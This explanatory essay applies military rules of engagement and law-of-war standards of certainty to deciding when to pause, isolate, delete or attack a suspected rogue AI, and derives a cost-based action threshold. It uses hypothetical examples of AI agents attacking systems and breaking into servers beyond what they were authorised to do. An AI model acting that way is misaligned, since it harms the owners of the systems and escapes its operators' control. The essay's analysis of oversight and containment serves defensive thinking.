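# Military positive identification rules as a model for acting against rogue AI

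## What positive identification, hostile act and hostile intent mean

Rules of engagement are orders that tell a military force when, where, against whom and how it may use force. US rules give a commander two grounds for attack. If the government has declared an enemy force hostile, the commander may attack its members whatever they are doing, but must first positively identify them, which means reaching reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target. The commander may attack anyone else only if they commit a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or show hostile intent (the threat of an imminent one).

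In 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked real computer systems. Defenders who suspect an agent of acting outside human control have to judge how sure to be before pausing it, deleting it or attacking the machines it runs on. Armed forces have been writing rules for a similar decision about using force since the 1950s. Whether these rules can also work for software depends largely on what their terms cover.

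### Who issues the rules, and what they are not

The Secretary of Defense approves standing rules for US operations abroad, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, issues them. The current public edition is dated 13 June 2005. Anyone can read its core definitions, but most of its guidance for particular settings (sea, air, space, computer networks) is secret. In the copy that the Department of Defense (2023) released under the Freedom of Information Act, many pages of that guidance are blank apart from their headings.

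The commander of US forces in a region can then supplement the standing rules for that region, and lower-level commanders can tighten them for a mission if they notify the Secretary. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in the US Army's Operational Law Handbook, gives the example of a task force commander who receives rules with no limit on unobserved indirect fire (artillery aimed at a place nobody on the firing side can see) and adds one. Where no such limit exists, a commander may generally use any lawful weapon or tactic without asking permission. A separate set of standing rules covers most military work inside the United States. Under those rules, by contrast, a commander needs the Secretary's permission to use a weapon or tactic that isn't on the approved list.

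Junior officers seldom read the full rules and troops never do, according to a Cambridge University Press textbook chapter, also titled *Rules of Engagement*. They get a summary instead, often on a pocket card. *Changing Operational Scenario*, a paper from the United Service Institution of India, says that other countries' forces take their rules from national authorities or, on international missions, from the governing body of an organisation acting with its members' agreement.

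Rules of engagement are separate from the law of war, the treaties and custom that bind every side in an armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) points out that the rules must always stay within that law. A government can make them stricter than the law for reasons that have nothing to do with law. The Army handbook mentions influencing world opinion, keeping a clash from escalating, and keeping a training deployment from turning into a combat one. A soldier can therefore break the rules of engagement without breaking the law of war. An attack that the law forbids remains unlawful even if the rules permit it. The law also has its own requirements about certainty.

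Unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and limits on the mission do not reduce either. They may, however, restrict individual self-defence by members of their unit. The 2005 edition merged the definitions of unit and individual self-defence to make this clear. The textbook chapter describes rules of engagement as never limiting self-defence, which is true for units but not quite for individuals.

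### The two routes to using force

Status-based targeting means attacking someone for belonging to a force declared hostile. The declaration can cover any civilian, paramilitary or military force, or terrorists. The Department of Defense blacked out the paragraph on who may make the declaration, but the Army handbook describes the authority as limited. After the declaration, US forces need not wait for a hostile act or hostile intent, because the basis for engagement "shifts from conduct to status", in the handbook's phrase. They may attack an enemy soldier who is asleep in a truck or driving away from the front. They may not attack people who are surrendering or who are out of the fight because of wounds or sickness.

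When a target's behaviour is not the basis for an attack, the decision depends on whether the person, vehicle or building belongs to the enemy. Positive identification is meant to establish this. The phrase does not appear in the part of the 2005 rules that contains the definitions, but soldiers encounter it in the rules for particular missions. For example, the textbook chapter describes how US infantry in Afghanistan could fire if they saw hostile intent or became the target of a hostile act, but had to positively identify any other target.

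Conduct-based targeting means using force against someone for a hostile act or hostile intent, whoever they are. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated for protection. Force that directly obstructs US forces in their mission or duties, such as recovering their own personnel, also counts. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against the same people and property, or the threat of force to obstruct that mission or those duties. A commander infers the threat from behaviour and circumstances, and does not have to establish anyone's private state of mind.

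Whether an attack is "imminent" depends on all the facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time, and a person at any level may make that judgement. The Department of Defense text adds that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", so a commander who believes an attack is coming need not wait until the last second. This also makes the word less precise, and two careful officers could reach quite different judgements about when an attack becomes imminent. The same document defines the word more tightly in its enclosure on counterdrug missions, where the definition helps determine when US troops must keep away from a police operation. There, "imminent" means that all available facts indicate that hostile action is about to occur.

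Limits still apply when a hostile act or hostile intent permits a unit to use force. When time and circumstances permit, the unit should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw or stop. The authority to use force lasts only while the hostile act or hostile intent continues. The force may exceed what the attacker used, but not what a decisive response requires. US commanders call this last limit proportionality. In the law of war, the term instead means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, as the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* explains.

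All of this wording dates from 2005, and there is no sign of a newer public version, though a classified one could exist. Just Security, a site on law and national security, traces the standing rules to 1994 and gives 2005 as the latest update. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement", and a Military.com article written in response, *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), still treated the 2005 instruction as the main basis for US practice.

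### A small boat approaches a warship

Suppose a motorboat leaves a crowded coast and heads at speed for a US warship.

In one version, a war is under way and the US government has declared the coastal state's navy hostile. The captain must determine whether the boat belongs to that navy. The hull may match a known class of patrol boat, and radar may have tracked the boat from a naval pier, but the same yard may also sell that hull to fishermen. If the captain is reasonably certain that the boat belongs to the hostile navy, the ship may fire without waiting to see a weapon, even if the boat is moving away or lying at anchor. The ship may not fire on a crew that is surrendering, and the law of war still protects any civilians nearby. If the captain cannot tell whose boat it is, the ship may not fire on the basis of the boat's status, however alarming its approach.

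In the other version, there is no declaration and the boat is unknown, so ownership is no longer the test. If the boat opens fire, that is a hostile act, and the ship may respond whether the crew are sailors, smugglers or pirates. The decision is harder when nothing has happened yet. The maritime part of the standing rules leaves that decision to commanders' best judgement, based on intelligence, political and military factors and technical capabilities. It also states that no list of actions will define hostile intent in every case. Examples followed, but the Department of Defense has removed nearly all of them. One surviving fragment reads only "Missile capable aircraft may display hostile intent when".

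So the captain warns the boat with a radio call, a siren or a shot across the bow. The warning gives the boat a chance to turn away, and its response is evidence of its intent. US soldiers at checkpoints have used signs, barriers, lasers and warning shots in the same way. The Army handbook calls this a "threat assessment process", because a driver's reaction helps soldiers judge what the driver means to do. A fishing skipper who hears the siren will probably turn, but one with a jammed throttle or a broken radio may not, so a lack of response makes an attack more likely but doesn't prove one. If the boat turns and the threat ends, the authority to fire ends too. The ship may chase and engage the boat only if the boat continues to commit hostile acts or show hostile intent.

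In 2020, President Donald Trump ordered the Navy to "shoot down and destroy" Iranian gunboats that harass its ships. In an essay in Just Security's *Rules of Engagement* collection, Michael Schmitt and Durward Johnson found that international law and the standing rules significantly limit that order. Without a declaration of hostility, a captain who knows exactly whose boat it is still has no authority to fire until the harassment amounts to a hostile act or hostile intent.

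### Rogue AI, and what a defender can do about it

A rogue AI is an AI system acting harmfully outside the control or authorisation of the people responsible for it. A chatbot that gives harmful medical advice is not rogue if it is working as its operator authorised, and an agent that edits a file without being asked is not rogue if the edit harms no one. An agent that a company sets to test its own defences is rogue if it breaks into a stranger's servers, even if the company could switch it off at any moment, because the company did not authorise the break-in. The definition does not require the AI to be conscious or malicious, much as hostile intent requires a threat but not a motive.

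A defender who suspects a rogue AI has more choices than a captain deciding whether to fire. These choices differ mainly in how much harm they would do if the system was not a threat.

| Action | Effect on the system | Cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | It keeps working while people or other software review what it does | Staff time and some loss of privacy |
| Restricting permissions | It loses some tools or network access | Slow or failed tasks |
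| Pausing | It stops, with its files and memory intact | Work halts until someone restarts it |
| Revoking credentials or isolating machines | It can no longer log in to other systems, or reach them | Services that share the accounts or machines may fail |
| Deleting a running copy, or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | It is gone, unless someone kept a backup | Lost work and lost evidence; with the weights, an expensive asset |
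| Breaking into machines elsewhere to disable it | It stops on hardware that other people own | Damage to bystanders, and perhaps a crime or a diplomatic incident |
| Physical attack on a data centre | The hardware is gone, along with everything else running there | Deaths, loss of unrelated services, possibly war |

Restricting, pausing and isolating are forms of containment, which stops further harm without destroying the system. The standing rules include similar measures for satellites. Anyone who controls a US satellite may move it or turn it off to protect it, and when a commander uses force in space, the preferred means are "localized, reversible, temporary effects". The comparison is loose, because turning off a satellite protects it from a threat, while pausing a suspect AI stops the threat itself. But the preference for reversible steps is easy to apply to AI, since a paused program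 can resume.

The steps available against a rogue AI depend on who is acting. The company running the system can pause or delete it in minutes. The victim of an intrusion usually cannot, and has to block the traffic, close the compromised accounts and find someone to call. Until recently, it was mostly governments that broke into other people's machines, but *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House authorised cyber firms to strike foreign targets in August 2026. Private companies may therefore have to decide how sure they need to be before they attack a system, as well as before they shut one down.

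### Three questions inside "identification"

For the captain, whose boat it is and what it is doing are separate questions. A suspected rogue AI also raises the question of who or what is in control. Answering any one of these questions can leave the others open.

The conduct route depends on whether the system is doing harm, which a defender can often determine from local records alone. If a process is copying a hospital's patient files to an unknown address, the defender can see this in the logs without knowing who or what is at the other end. The main complication is permission, because a hired security tester and a burglar can do the same things to a network.

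Responders need to know whether an AI is acting on its own or as a person's tool. US commanders face a similar problem in air defence. Before using force in self-defence against an aircraft, they are to consider whether hijackers have taken control from the crew, whether the aircraft is derelict or a drone, and whether the crew is in distress or lost. The radar track could look the same in each case. Likewise, an agent that steals files on a thief's orders may leave nearly the same logs as one that steals them unprompted, but the two cases call for different responses. Deleting the agent does little to stop a thief who can start another copy. When nobody is directing the agent, there is nobody to arrest or deter, and its operator may be glad to help stop it. Many cases will fall in between, with a person setting a lawful goal and the agent choosing unlawful means.

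Attribution, the work of establishing who or what is behind an attack, includes determining whose system it is. For an AI system, that question can have several correct answers at once. One company trained the model, another may run it, a customer set the task, and the machine it runs on may belong to someone who is also a victim. The standing rules had taken account of this last complication by 2005. The Department of Defense blacked out almost all of one page in their enclosure on information operations, but two lines remain. One lists actions to identify the source of a hostile act, and the other lists actions that affect "intermediary and adversary systems temporarily and minimally", wording that allows for attacks passing through the computers of people who are not the enemy.

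A defender needs more of these answers for some actions than for others. To block an intruder at the edge of its own network, it needs only the answer about harm, just as the warship's crew needs only to see the boat open fire. To ask an operator to pause a system, it needs to know whom to contact. To destroy a data centre, it needs all three answers, because the building's owner, its other tenants and the country it is in may have had no part in the harm.

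## How certain the law requires an attacker to be

Regardless of the rules of engagement, the law of war forbids attacks on civilians, requires attackers to verify their targets, and protects people whose status remains in doubt. But it has never set a numerical threshold for that doubt.

### The duty to verify and the rule on doubt

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. *On Target* (Schmitt and Widmar, 2014) counts 173 member states. The United States and Israel have not joined, but both accept nearly all of the treaty's targeting rules as customary law, which binds every state.

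Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, so the duty grows with the means available. A headquarters with a drone overhead and a week to decide has to check far more than a patrol under fire. In *Know Your Enemy*, a doctoral thesis on American, British and German practice, Marchant (2019) argues that better technology has raised the standard of intelligence expected of attackers over the past two decades. Marchant concedes that the standard is still far from clear, partly because states keep their targeting procedures secret.

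Two other articles deal with doubt that remains after verification. Under Article 50, attackers must consider a person a civilian if they doubt whether the person is one. Article 52 requires them to presume, when in doubt, that the enemy is not using normally civilian buildings, such as houses, schools and places of worship, for military action. Lawyers disagree about objects with mixed uses, such as communications facilities. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, argue in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the presumption does not cover them. Schmitt and Schauss think in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that doubt can rule out an attack on those objects too.

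Schmitt and Schauss reject a literal reading of Article 50, which would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained. They reason that armed forces have long attacked targets despite some doubt, and other states have not treated every such attack as unlawful. It is difficult to say how much doubt makes an attack unlawful.

The delegates who drafted the treaty between 1974 and 1977 tried and failed to settle how certain an attacker must be. Australia proposed that a doubtful person should count as a civilian until someone established otherwise. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed that the protection should last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected both amendments. Some delegates also wanted an exception for buildings in the zone where opposing armies meet, but this failed too, although the conference's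 rapporteur warned against writing a rule that everyone knew soldiers were unlikely to obey.

The delegates did leave a minimum requirement. Three participants, Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf, later wrote in an influential commentary on the treaty that attackers must act honestly on the information they have, and that speculation is not enough. Schmitt and Schauss found no opposition to this minimum. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, goes further and asks attackers to be as certain as they reasonably can be in the circumstances. The circumstances listed in its 2009 guidance include the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision would probably do to the attacker's own forces or to civilians.

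### Why there is no percentage

A treaty that required 90% certainty, for example, would hold a sentry with two seconds to decide to the same standard as a planning staff with two weeks. If the standard were strict enough for the staff, the sentry could hardly ever fire, but lowering it to suit the sentry would excuse careless planning.

Soldiers would also have no way to calculate the figure. Suppose a patrol sees a man digging beside a road at night. He may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain, and the patrol has no record of how often each explanation has been true on that road. The patrol could guess a percentage, but the guess would be no more reliable than the judgement behind it. The United States military similarly warns, in a footnote to its current manual, against reading the presumption of civilian status as if complex courtroom rules of evidence governed combat.

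Governments have instead described the level of doubt in words. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that a person gets the benefit of the doubt only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed all the available information. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation. The second part may matter more in practice because it lets danger to the attacker's own side affect how much doubt is acceptable. For example, a British commander under ambush could target a person of uncertain status whom they would treat as a civilian on a quiet day.

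France made a comparable reservation about protecting troops, and Norway's manual similarly weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine recognises a presumption of civilian status for objects but not for people. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of international law for cyber operations, reaches almost the opposite result. It reports agreement among its experts that customary law requires the presumption for people, but disagreement over whether any presumption covers objects. This leaves a large gap, since a cyber operation usually hits objects first. The manual also describes the level of doubt that triggers the presumption as unsettled.

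### The American manual before and after 2023

The US Department of Defense publishes its interpretation of these rules in its Law of War Manual. The first edition, in 2015, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows, and that it might encourage defenders to hide among civilians, which would put those civilians in more danger. The manual did, however, rule out attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations".

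Legal scholars and members of Congress objected, and in March 2022 the Department of Defense's general counsel, Caroline Krass, promised a review. On 31 July 2023 the department reversed its position and announced a "legal duty" to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, sets out the new wording. Commanders start from this presumption. To overcome it, they must honestly believe that the target is military and must have taken feasible steps to verify this. The manual sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof" and expressly allows an attack when some doubt remains.

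What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage expected. Knowing only that someone is a man of military age is never enough, and the manual gives this as an example of speculation.

A new section of the manual lists ways to verify a target. Commanders can check how reliable their information is, compare the location with lists of protected sites, observe the target with surveillance aircraft, and review old approvals when circumstances change. They can also send a message and watch the response, as a warship's captain does when hailing an unknown boat. The manual requires "feasible precautions", while the commonly cited treaty wording is "all feasible precautions". Critics in Congress argued that leaving out "all" dangerously lowers the standard.

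The reversal also has opponents. Dunlap (2023), in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters*, argued that it could put both groups at risk. Nasu and Watts noted that Article 50 uses "considered" for people while Article 52 uses "presumed" for buildings, and inferred that the drafters did not want a formal presumption for people. That inference is weak, because Bothe, Partsch and Solf's commentary treats the two words as synonyms in Article 50. Nasu and Watts's better point is that the treaty's rule applies only in cases of doubt, whereas the American presumption applies to everyone from the start. In that respect the United States, which never joined the treaty, has adopted a broader rule than the treaty's.

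In Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, a lawyer who used to advise US commanders objects that legal advisers must now tell a commander to presume that a target is civilian, without being able to say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War Manual*, likewise found that the revision created confusion about how to carry it out. The complaint is fair, but the 2015 edition did not give a degree of certainty either. Both editions leave the decision to good-faith judgement and forbid guessing. Under the revision, however, it is clear that a commander with no useful information about a person should not attack.

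There is no sign that the presumption was later revised, but the support around it has weakened. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the department has since gutted its programme for reducing civilian harm.

### What reasonable certainty and near certainty apply to

At the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the US military adopted positive identification for ground combat to turn the law's distinction between soldiers and civilians into an instruction troops could follow. "Reasonable certainty" is therefore a military phrase for a legal duty and does not appear in the treaty. Israel used the same phrase to describe the standard its forces applied in Gaza in 2014.

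The phrase "reasonable certainty" can mislead. Lieutenant Colonel John Merriam, whom Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* quotes, objects that it makes reasonableness sound like a fixed amount of certainty. He argues that a reasonable judgement may come close to certainty at a high headquarters with plenty of intelligence and time, but a small unit that has to decide quickly with little information needs much less. Schmitt and Schauss make a similar complaint about the word "positive", which they found confused the American and allied troops they taught.

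The newer phrase, "near certainty," comes from presidential policy on counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones. Both phrases are easy to misread unless the reader knows what the attacker has to be certain of. An official approving a drone strike on a named militant faces three separate questions.

| Question | What the law of war requires | What US policy for these strikes required |
|---|---|---|
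| Is this person a lawful target? | A reasonable judgement in good faith, after feasible checks | No stated standard in the presidential guidance, though military rules under it supplied one |
| Is the approved target there? | No separate test, if everyone there is a lawful target | Near certainty under President Obama; reasonable certainty under the Trump administration's reported replacement |
| Will bystanders be hurt? | Expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the attacker must take feasible steps to reduce it | Near certainty that no civilian will be hurt or killed |

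The middle row shows why relaxing a standard need not break the law. If a group of enemy fighters is in a camp, the law allows an attack on them whether or not their leader is with them, so a government that waits until it is nearly certain the leader is present does so by choice. Just Security also found the bottom row ambiguous. An official can hardly be nearly certain that no civilian will die without being nearly certain that the target is not a civilian, so the promise about bystanders could also be read as setting a high standard for identifying the target.

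Just Security argues that the law may require something close to near certainty in the places where this policy applied. An official far from any battlefield may have weeks to decide, good intelligence, several chances to strike and no troops in danger. More checking is then feasible, so accepting much doubt would be unreasonable. For the target's identity, this follows fairly directly from the duty to verify. The argument is weaker for bystanders, because the law accepts some expected civilian deaths as long as they are not excessive and the attacker has tried to reduce them. The requirement of near certainty that nobody else would be hurt was therefore policy rather than law, and the president could suspend it for a particular operation or region.

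### Three proposals for setting the level

If the required certainty varies, commanders need some idea of what changes it and by how much. Legal scholars have offered several answers, but disagree most about whether a very valuable target can justify attacking on weak evidence.

Schmitt and Schauss propose a comparison. In their account an attack on an uncertain target is lawful when

*value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it*

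The probability of achieving the effect depends on the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the chance that the strike will kill or damage it, and how closely that result is connected to the wider effect. The probability of unintended harm is the chance of misidentification multiplied by the chance that the strike does its damage. If disrupting the enemy's command would be very valuable, an attacker may accept considerable doubt about whether the man in a building is the commander, but the same doubt about a low-ranking fighter might make the attack unlawful.

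They do not intend anyone to calculate with this, since nobody can measure most of the quantities. They argue by analogy that the law already requires weighing military advantage against civilian harm to judge whether harm to bystanders is excessive, so it should require the same weighing when the target's identity is uncertain. Some government manuals support this. Norway's manual takes account of the attack's importance, and the revised American manual lists expected military advantage among the factors. The ICRC's list supports their argument less, because it includes urgency and the harm from a mistake but not the value of the target.

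The analogy is also incomplete, because the rule on excessive harm deals with bystanders near a lawful target, whereas the rule on doubt concerns whether there is a lawful target at all. Suppose the man in the building is twice as likely to be a civilian as to be the commander, and the commander's death would certainly disrupt the enemy. If the comparison were the only test, the attack would still pass if the disruption was worth more than twice the harm of killing a civilian. An attacker in that position does not seem to have treated a doubtful person as a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss accept that speculation is never enough, but they set no other minimum on the evidence.

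Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army lawyer, wanted a more definite standard in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component* (2012). He borrowed from the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. American courts let a police officer pat down a suspect's clothing on fairly little evidence, but require much more before police enter a home. The more serious the intrusion, the more information the officer needs, because a mistake does more damage. Corn argued that soldiers, like police officers, have to act reasonably under pressure and could use a similar scale.

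As Schmitt and Schauss summarise the scheme, it has four levels:

- For ordinary enemy troops and equipment, reasonable suspicion is enough.
- For objects that normally have a civilian use, the attacker needs probable cause, the standard for most arrests and search warrants.
- For civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, the evidence must make it more likely than not that they are doing so.
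- For unconventional targets outside active war zones, the evidence must be clear and convincing.

Military lawyers could teach these levels more easily than an instruction to be reasonable. The levels would also distinguish a battle against a uniformed army from a strike on a suspected militant in a country at peace. But a soldier has to know what kind of target is in view before choosing a level, and that is often what is in doubt. A man with a rifle could be an enemy fighter, a civilian who has joined the fighting, or a farmer guarding sheep. American courts also do not require probable cause to reach a likelihood of more than half, so Corn's second level could permit an attack on a house or school that is probably civilian, despite Article 52. Corn presented the scheme as a proposal and warned against letting the law of policing define the law of the battlefield. No government appears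 to have adopted it.

Adil Haque, also a law professor, starts from the moral claim that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop a dangerous person who then kills one. If that is right, a missed threat and a wrong strike do not count equally even when each costs one innocent life. Haque accordingly asks for more certainty as the danger from holding back gets smaller. Schmitt and Schauss describe one of Haque's examples, in which a soldier sees three armed men:

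- If they pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents.
- If they seem about to attack a similar number of soldiers or civilians, it is enough to be reasonably confident of this.
- If they seem about to attack a much larger number, a reasonable belief is enough.

Even at the lowest level of certainty, Haque's 2017 book required the evidence that someone is a lawful target to clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and to be reliable enough to support a belief at all. A target's value can reduce the certainty required, but not below this minimum. The attack on the man who was probably a civilian would not meet it, however important the commander.

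Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings moral philosophy into the law. That is partly true of the distinction between killing and letting die, but Just Security notes that Haque also relies on two treaty rules, the duty to take feasible precautions and the rule on doubt. The stronger objection is that governments have not accepted such a demanding standard. Under the British reading, a soldier may attack the three men who pose no immediate threat unless substantial doubt remains, and the American manual permits an attack with "some doubt". Customary law depends on what states do and believe they must do, so Haque's scheme is better understood as an argument for what the law should require.

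Schmitt and Schauss's sliding scale is the account of existing law that best fits national manuals. It is weakest at the bottom of the scale, where Haque's requirement that the evidence clearly favour a lawful target gives more effect to the words of Article 50. All of these scholars would ask for more certainty when a mistake would do more harm to civilians, but none derives from the law a single figure for how certain an attacker must be.

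### When soldiers fire in self-defence

Soldiers who fire because of someone's conduct often call it self-defence, and the standing rules encourage this by linking hostile acts and hostile intent to self-defence. John Cherry and Michael Rizzotti, both US officers, argue in Articles of War's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) that self-defence is usually the wrong legal basis during a war. The treaties on armed conflict barely mention individual self-defence, but they do provide that civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities.

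What a soldier has to be sure of depends on the legal basis for using force. When a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a soldier relying on direct participation must reasonably conclude that the driver is joining the fighting, while one relying on self-defence must conclude that the driver poses an imminent threat. These conclusions are nearly the same while the car is approaching, but they differ afterwards. If a gunman has just left a firefight, self-defence no longer allows soldiers to shoot him, but the American view of direct participation may still allow it. Cherry and Rizzotti fear that troops who think only in terms of self-defence will let lawful targets go. More than 150,000 troops received a 2007 card of rules for Iraq that listed hostile acts and hostile intent but did not mention direct participation.

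Gary Corn (2016), who was the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, blames the same wording for the opposite problem in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* He argues that the standing rules wrongly merge the self-defence of the nation, the unit and the individual. The merger dates from the 1980s, when the rules mainly covered warships shadowing the Soviet navy. An attack on a warship could reasonably count as an attack on the United States, so the drafters borrowed the language of Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which recognises a state's "inherent right" to defend itself. The same definitions apply to a platoon protecting food aid from armed bandits, even though it is not defending the nation.

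Corn argues that as the United States took a broader view of when a country may strike first, that view spread to platoons and individual soldiers, and that the words "inherent right" persuaded many soldiers that they have a personal right to use force which no commander can limit. Corn's example is First Lieutenant Michael Behenna, who took a detainee into the Iraqi desert for an unauthorised interrogation, pointed a pistol at him and shot him dead. Behenna claimed that the man had lunged for the gun. The appeal court held that Behenna had lost any right to self-defence by committing an armed assault, but 37 retired generals and admirals asked the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction. Corn argues that soldiers on duty use force as agents of the state, so the limits on their self-defence should come from domestic and human rights law on how state agents may use force, and attacks under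 the law of war should be treated separately.

The rules that US Marines received for the second battle of Fallujah in 2004 are the clearest evidence for the argument. Nobody had declared any force hostile, so the Marines could fire only in self-defence. But the rules treated anyone openly carrying arms in the area as committing a hostile act or showing hostile intent, unless there was evidence to the contrary. This let Marines attack a class of people on sight in the name of self-defence. It also came close to reversing Article 50, since doubt about an armed person counted in favour of attacking. Corn accepts that the purpose was to limit civilian casualties in a city where insurgents hid among the population.

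Corn's evidence for a wider trend is weaker. It comes from interviews with officers and articles by military lawyers, some of whom described units drawing insurgents into a fight so that they could claim self-defence. Corn does not say how many such cases there were, and he believes that the vast majority of these engagements were lawful on other grounds. Confusion about self-defence is more dangerous outside a war, where direct participation in hostilities cannot make an attack lawful. One officer told Corn that troops sent to Haiti after the 2010 earthquake arrived with an overly aggressive idea of self-defence learned in Afghanistan.

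Corn's complaint is compatible with Cherry and Rizzotti's, because a vague idea of self-defence can lead one soldier to shoot at a distant, possible threat and another to hold fire against a lawful target who is walking away.

### Honest and reasonable mistakes

Suppose that soldiers at the checkpoint kill the driver of the speeding car, then find that it had failed brakes and no bomb. According to Cherry and Rizzotti, who draw on the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, the soldiers have not violated the law of war if their mistake was both honest and reasonable. In that case, they are not guilty of a war crime, and their government does not owe compensation for a breach of that law, though it may choose to pay the family.

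Investigators have to judge the soldiers on what they knew at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he believed Soviet forces were pursuing them. The Soviets were not, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he honestly held that belief, given the information he had. The case concerned the destruction of property, so it is a less direct precedent for killing someone by mistake.

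Cherry and Rizzotti also relied on the United States' refusal to recognise a presumption of civilian status, a position it abandoned two years after they wrote. Their conclusion probably still holds, because under the revised manual commanders are still judged on their good faith and the information available to them. The soldiers must now presume that the driver is a civilian, but the car's speed and the driver's response to warnings can overcome that presumption.

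If the soldiers could easily have checked and did not, their side may have broken the duty to verify, even though they sincerely thought they were under attack. An honest but careless soldier may not be personally guilty of the war crime of attacking civilians under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, because that crime requires intent. The soldier's armed forces can still prosecute or discipline carelessness, or a breach of stricter rules of engagement.

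## The cost calculation behind an action threshold

Schmitt and Schauss compare the value of an attack with the harm of a mistake. They did not intend the comparison for calculation, but even rough numbers show why some actions need strong evidence and others need very little. Rearranging the comparison gives an action threshold, the probability that a target is hostile above which acting is better than holding back. Medical researchers worked out the same kind of threshold in the 1970s for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease.

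### Deriving the threshold

The calculation needs four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the target is hostile.
- *W* is the cost of a wrong strike, which is action against a target that was not a threat.
- *M* is the harm of a missed threat, which is failure to act against a target that was a threat.
- *e* is the share of that harm that the action would prevent, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

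A defender who holds back loses *M* if the target is hostile and nothing otherwise, so the average loss is *pM*. A defender who acts loses *W* if the target is harmless. If the target is hostile, the defender still suffers whatever the action fails to prevent, which is (1 − *e*)*M*. Acting therefore has the lower average loss when

*(1 − p)W + p(1 − e)M < pM*

Taking *p*(1 − *e*)*M* from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)*W* < *peM*. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

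*p > W / (W + eM)*

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the medical version as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The two formulas are the same if *B* is *eM* and *H* is *W*.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to pause a computing job. A needless pause would do 1 unit of harm in lost work, a rogue job left alone would do 200 units, and pausing a rogue job would prevent all of that harm. The probability of the job being rogue at which pausing becomes worthwhile is 1/(1 + 200), or about 0.5%, so the company should pause the job even if it is 99% likely to be innocent.

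Suppose a government is deciding whether to destroy a data centre where a rogue AI may be running. Destroying the wrong building would do as much harm as leaving the AI alone (*W* = *M*). The attack would prevent only half of the AI's harm, because copies are running elsewhere (*e* = 0.5). The threshold is 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67%. It would be 50% if the attack stopped all the harm, and 91% if it stopped only a tenth.

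### Conditions for using the formula

The formula counts *W* only when the target was harmless. That suits a pause, since nobody wanted the rogue job's work. But destroying a data centre kills the night staff and cuts off other customers whether or not a rogue AI was inside. Djulbegovic and colleagues have another version for treatments whose side effects harm sick and healthy patients alike. In the notation used here, it is *p* > *W*/(*eM*). The threshold for the pause stays at about 0.5%, but the threshold for the data centre becomes 200%, which no evidence can reach, because the attack would certainly cause harm *W* and could prevent at most half that much. A real attack would probably fall between the two versions, because some of its harms, such as diplomatic damage, would be smaller if the AI turned out to be there.

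The defender also has to estimate the probability and the harm separately. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of double counting when doctors define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent, and a defender can make the same error with "rogue" because harm is part of its definition. Suppose half of all agents acting without permission do no damage. A defender can allow for this by halving *p* or by halving *M*, but doing both would make the threat look half as serious as it is.

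Finally, the formula compares average losses. This is easy to defend for a company that makes thousands of decisions about pausing jobs, since its gains and losses will roughly average out. A government that might destroy one data centre in its history has no such series of decisions to average over. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who wants to adapt decision theory to an ethics of rights and duties, rejects this long-run argument altogether. In *Duty and Doubt*, he still defends weighing each outcome in proportion to its probability, arguing that any choice under risk has to combine what is at stake with how likely it is.

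### What one alert is worth

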